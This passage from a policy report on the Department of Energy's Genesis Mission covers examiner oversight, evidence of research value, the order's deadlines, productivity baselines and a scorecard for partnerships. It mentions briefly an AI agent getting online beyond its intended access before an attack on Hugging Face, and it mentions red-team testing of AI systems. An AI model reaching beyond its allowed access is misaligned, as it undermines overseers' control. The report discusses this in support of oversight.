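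A hazard scale would help research partnerships because a laboratory could require the same protection for every model at a given level, whichever company made it. Six months is probably too short to develop the scale well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar objection to another federal framework, whose audits and evaluations depend on methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and that it expects will take several years to build. The national laboratories also have a conflict of interest, since they would help write the scale while using models donated by the developers it would apply to. The liability rules would do little for civilian science because they cover only military and intelligence work.

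Examiners who work at one company for years may come to see its problems as its managers do. To reduce this risk, ARI describes a scenario in which resident examiners follow a model's development and a visiting team from a national laboratory then tests the model before the company uses it internally. Each visiting specialist tests for one type of risk at every developer, so they can notice when one company is falling behind the others.

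Government staff also have access that private assessors lack. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity or security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through unreviewed. For its own work, a partnership can instead keep using the old model until someone has reviewed the new one.

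DOE can place examiners in its own projects without waiting for Congress. Four examiners could cover the 12 Phase II projects announced in October. At an illustrative $300,000 each per year, they would cost $3.6 million over three years, or 2.3% of the $159 million in awards. They should be able to read logs and talk to any member of the project without a partner's permission, and to pause an AI agent for up to 72 hours while someone more senior decides what to do. Their reports should go to the inspector general as well as to the officials who run the Mission, because those officials want it to succeed. Each examiner should move to a different group of projects every year or two.

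## Judging whether a partnership has worked

Examiners can find out whether partners followed their own rules, but a project can follow every rule and produce nothing useful. To judge the work itself, a funder needs to separate four kinds of evidence. For a project that uses AI to find reactor alloys, they might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Evidence | What it covers | Alloy project |
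|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the partners contribute | $5 million, 20 staff and a year of computing credits |
| Outputs | What the project produces | A trained model, eight papers and 50 proposed alloys |
| Results | Discoveries that others have confirmed | Four alloys that performed as predicted in an outside laboratory's tests |
| Added value | Results that would not have happened otherwise | One alloy, because older methods would probably have found the other three |

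Most announcements report inputs and outputs. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet for the first anniversary, leads with the number of projects and institutions, the companies' contributions and a new supercomputer. Agencies report these partly because they know on the day of an announcement how much money they have raised, while results can take years. When DOE announced the first awards in July, Gil said he looked forward to seeing the teams "demonstrate new research workflows", according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But agencies also have a reason to avoid measuring added value, because they might find that the public money made no difference.

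A partnership's inputs and outputs can grow without more research taking place. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* reports that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million to the Mission in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, so most of its contribution was to come from a budget year that had not begun. The article also reports that the Mission's list of national challenges grew from 26 to 33, partly by including subsets of existing challenges.

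Some outputs are easy to mistake for results. The Department of Energy says GridFM 2.0 will simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours. The simulations will help only if they match how the grid behaves and lead planners to make better decisions. A result would be, for example, a power line that cost less or prevented more blackouts than the one planners would otherwise have chosen.

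Added value is the hardest to establish, and several of the Mission's first-year achievements began before the Mission did. According to the fact sheet, DOE brought the Lux supercomputer online in less than a year. That is true counting from the executive order in November 2025, but DOE and AMD had announced Lux the month before. The American Science Cloud also dates from October 2025, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation*. The Washington think tank IFP found that the original 26 challenges came largely from existing projects at the national laboratories. The Mission may have sped up all of this work, but the results can't be credited entirely to it.

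DOE could estimate added value by comparing teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly missed one. Suppose 100 teams just above the line receive $750,000 each, and 40 of them produce a confirmed result within three years. Of 100 similar teams just below the line, 30 do so with other money. The awards then added about ten results, at a cost of $7.5 million each. Dividing the same $75 million by all 40 results would give a much more flattering $1.9 million. (These figures are illustrative.)

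DOE's records have supported this kind of study before. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the department's rankings of small companies that applied for research grants. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while the much larger second-stage grants had little effect. A funder that counted only successful companies would have missed that difference.

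### The first year against the order's deadlines

Executive Order 14363 set deadlines for several tasks but does not require DOE to publish the work, so outsiders often cannot tell whether DOE finished on time.

| Task | Due | What DOE has shown publicly | Confirmation from outside DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit at least 20 challenges | 23 January 2026 | 26 challenges in February, 33 in July | The number, but not the submission date |
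| Identify first data and models, and plan how to add more data | 24 March 2026 | Progress on datasets, but apparently no plan | None found |
| Seek to demonstrate a first working capability | 21 August 2026 | A recorded demonstration on 22 July | Reporters saw the video, but no outside test is public |
| Report to the president | 24 November 2026 | A fact sheet and a letter, but apparently no report | None found |

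DOE clearly produced enough challenges. It had 60 days to send its list to the White House, which then had 30 days to coordinate a longer one. The public list in February fits that schedule but does not prove that DOE met its 60-day deadline. Other agencies have since taken part, and NASA says it introduced its own challenges on space systems and on finding discoveries in its archives.

The data plan is harder to judge. In late October, the Department of Energy's library of Genesis documents contained the challenges, the awards list and two reports on universities and training, but no data plan, though one may exist inside the government. Gil told FedScoop that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to a common standard, which is progress even if the department never finished the plan. The library also had no sign of two other pieces of work the order required: a list of available computing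 resources (due 22 February) and a review of robotic laboratories (due 22 July).

DOE showed the Platform at a summit in Washington a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a video, played after several delays, of users choosing an AI model, generating an access key and starting work. Some people in the audience were disappointed that DOE had recorded it in advance. One national laboratory's director said his staff looked forward to using the Platform "as it emerges", which suggests that it was not yet in general use.

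The Federal Register text required DOE to "seek to demonstrate" a capability for at least one national challenge, not just provide a way to log in. FedScoop does not connect the video to a particular challenge. Researchers at the Advanced Light Source write in *American Science and Security Cloud* that they have been using the Platform in their work. That is better evidence than a video, but they work at a DOE facility. DOE probably met this deadline as worded, because the order only required it to try. The demonstration would have been more convincing if a university team had logged in and repeated a known result while the audience watched.

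The annual report must cover measurable scientific advances, publications, prototypes, student participation and the outcomes of partnerships. The list is good because it includes results as well as outputs. On the anniversary, DOE published its fact sheet, and Gil wrote a letter to the scientific community, which *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* describes. Neither is clearly the report that the order requires. DOE could settle all four questions by publishing each task's completion date and an unclassified summary of the work.

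### Doubling the productivity of American research

The Mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That goal is not in the executive order, which promises only to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment". The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that Gil spoke of doubling research productivity when the Mission began. His anniversary letter also dates the goal to the signing of the order, so the decade should end in November 2035.

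Gil told MeriTalk that the goal applies to the $1 trillion the country spends each year on research and development. DOE's Office of Science received $8.4 billion, less than 1% of that. If each research dollar is equally productive today, the office would have to become about 120 times as productive to double the national total on its own. Most of any doubling must therefore come from companies and agencies that DOE does not fund. Many of them would use AI without the Mission, so the country could reach the goal even if the Mission contributed very little.

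One broad measure of research productivity is an economy's productivity growth divided by the number of researchers it took to produce it, adjusted for their wages. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that US research productivity, measured this way, had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s, because the country kept adding researchers without getting faster growth.

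That decline makes the choice of baseline important. If it continued for ten years, research productivity would fall to about 59% of today's level. Doubling today's level would then mean reaching 3.4 times what the trend predicts, while doubling the predicted level would mean a rise of only 17% from today. Either could be called "doubling", so DOE should say which one it means.

The measure is also poorly suited to a ten-year programme. A discovery in 2034 may not affect economic growth until the 2040s. And if AI makes offices and factories more efficient, the economy will grow faster and research will appear more productive, even if laboratories have not changed.

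Counting papers or patents would be quicker but much easier to distort, since AI can help a scientist write twice as many papers without discovering anything more. Measuring speed can also be misleading. In February 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that Gil predicted research would speed up a hundredfold. Even if AI makes some steps of a project 100 times faster, it won't shorten the test for an alloy that needs a year in a reactor.

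A more useful approach is to measure the cost of each confirmed result in particular fields. Suppose laboratories spent $30 million on reactor alloys from 2023 to 2025 and found six that met a fixed standard, at $5 million each. If they spend the same amount, adjusted for inflation, from 2033 to 2035 and find 12, productivity in that field has doubled. A three-year baseline is safer than a single year, which might have been unusually good or bad. Outside experts should apply the same standard in both periods, preferably without knowing which period an alloy comes from. Impact needs a separate measure, such as how many of the alloys manufacturers use, because laboratories could find twice as many alloys without manufacturers using any more of them.

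DOE would need to collect the baseline soon, while people still remember what the old projects cost and how long they took. It could start with SYNAPS-I, a Genesis project described in Berkeley Lab's interview, which aims to cut the time needed to analyse some experiments from months to almost real time. Nobody will be able to check that improvement unless the laboratories record how long the analysis takes now.

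MeriTalk reported that Gil and two laboratory directors declined to define the Mission's success by a single outcome because they expect some fields to move faster than others. IFP argues that DOE has too many goals and should choose a few with numerical targets. It praises the nuclear energy challenge, which aims to halve schedules and cut operating costs by more than half. A single target for the whole Mission would encourage DOE to neglect everything else, but each challenge can have its own target. The nuclear target still needs a baseline, because halving the schedule of the slowest recent reactor would be much easier than halving that of the fastest.

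### What earlier partnerships achieved

The best-known American precedent is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 semiconductor companies formed in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies before and after the consortium began. They estimated that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year in total.

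Irwin and Klenow thought the fall in members' research spending more likely meant that they had stopped paying separately for the same work than that the partnership had failed. That saving would be a benefit, but it would also weaken the case for the subsidy, because companies that save $300 million a year by cooperating have good reason to pay for the cooperation themselves. The companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the study could not account for. Lower spending also does not show whether members learned as much as before.

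*The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2003) found the opposite effect on spending in a survey of 220 company laboratories. Those that had CRADAs with federal laboratories obtained more patents and spent more of their own money on research. Other kinds of contact with federal laboratories had no clear link to either. Part of the difference may arise because companies that already take research seriously are more likely to sign a CRADA.

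Company spending therefore fell in one apparent success and rose in another. Partners should agree beforehand whether they expect it to rise or fall. A shared data format should reduce spending, because several laboratories no longer have to prepare the same files. A joint project on a new fuel should increase spending if the company trusts the results enough to develop them.

Patent counts also need a check on quality. Jaffe and Lerner (2001), in *Reinventing Public R&D*, found that DOE's laboratories patented much more after Congress changed the rules in the 1980s, with no fall in quality as measured by how often later patents cited the new ones. The same check would be useful for AI-assisted papers and inventions, although citations take years to accumulate.

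The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium is the closest precedent for donated computing. The White House, DOE and IBM launched it in March 2020 to give researchers free time on supercomputers owned by companies, universities and government laboratories. Gil, who then ran IBM's research division, helped set it up. The consortium grew to more than 40 members and supported over 100 projects. *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers reviewed proposals and matched them to machines within days.

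This shows that a public-private pool can allocate computing very quickly, at least in an emergency. It is much weaker evidence that the pool sped up treatments or vaccines, because nobody compared the supported projects with similar ones that had to find computers elsewhere. The Genesis Mission will have the same gap unless DOE tracks unsuccessful applicants.

These studies apply only partly to AI. SEMATECH's members were rivals with a common manufacturing problem, while the Genesis partners include suppliers who hope to sell to the laboratories. A frontier model may also be out of date before an evaluation ends, whereas a semiconductor process stayed in use for years. The finding on CRADAs probably applies best, because it fits what AI projects need. A company that assigns its own engineers to a problem is more likely to learn from a laboratory than one that signs an MOU or donates credits.

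### A short scorecard

A partnership can track most of what matters with six measures. The targets below are examples, and each project should set its own targets before it starts.

| Measure | How to count it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Results independently reproduced | Results that an outside team has confirmed, divided by all the results the project claims | 30% within two years |
| Accuracy of stated errors | Share of new measurements that fall inside the model's 90% ranges | 85–95% |
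| Cost of a confirmed result | Total cost, including donated computing, divided by confirmed results | Half the baseline by 2035 |
| Added value | Confirmed results, minus those of similar teams without an award | More than the same money achieves in ordinary grants |
| Time to revoke access | From the first report of a problem until the last site blocks the account | One hour for restricted data |
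| Time from flaw to repair | From the first sighting of a flaw until someone has tested the repair | Seven days for serious flaws |

Each measure can make a project look better than it is if the partners count selectively. Suppose a team claims 40 results, and outsiders try to reproduce 12 and confirm 9. The team could report a success rate of 75%, but outsiders have confirmed only 23% of its claims. The scorecard should give both figures, because together they show how reliable the tested results were and how much remains untested.

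A median response time can hide a slow site. If eight laboratories block a stolen account within ten minutes and a ninth takes three days, the median is still no more than ten minutes, but the intruder has had three days of access at the ninth. The partners should measure repair time from when anyone first sees a flaw. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent, but one of its teams had seen an agent get online weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Measuring from a formal report would record only the quick repair. The partners should also publish the number of flaws they found, so that a team cannot improve its score by looking less hard.

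DOE already does some of the work it would need to measure. Gil said in February that the Genesis Mission's teams had simulated AI attacks on their own systems "from day one" and improved their defences afterwards, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. Publishing repair times would show how quickly the teams fix the weaknesses they find.

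Better records could make results easier to reproduce. Arcee AI (2026), an American developer, is building an open-weight model called Genesis-Science-1 with DOE. The company plans for the system to record the prompts, tools, code changes and data behind each run, and for scientists to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Such a record would let another team repeat a calculation in days, but checking a claim about a real material would still require a new measurement.

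Reproducing results costs money that small teams don't have. Two per cent of a $750,000 award is $15,000, which might not pay for a single experiment. Two per cent of the $293 million funding call is almost $5.9 million, enough to check nearly 60 results if each check cost $100,000. DOE should hold this money centrally and choose the results at random, because teams would probably nominate the ones most likely to be reproduced.
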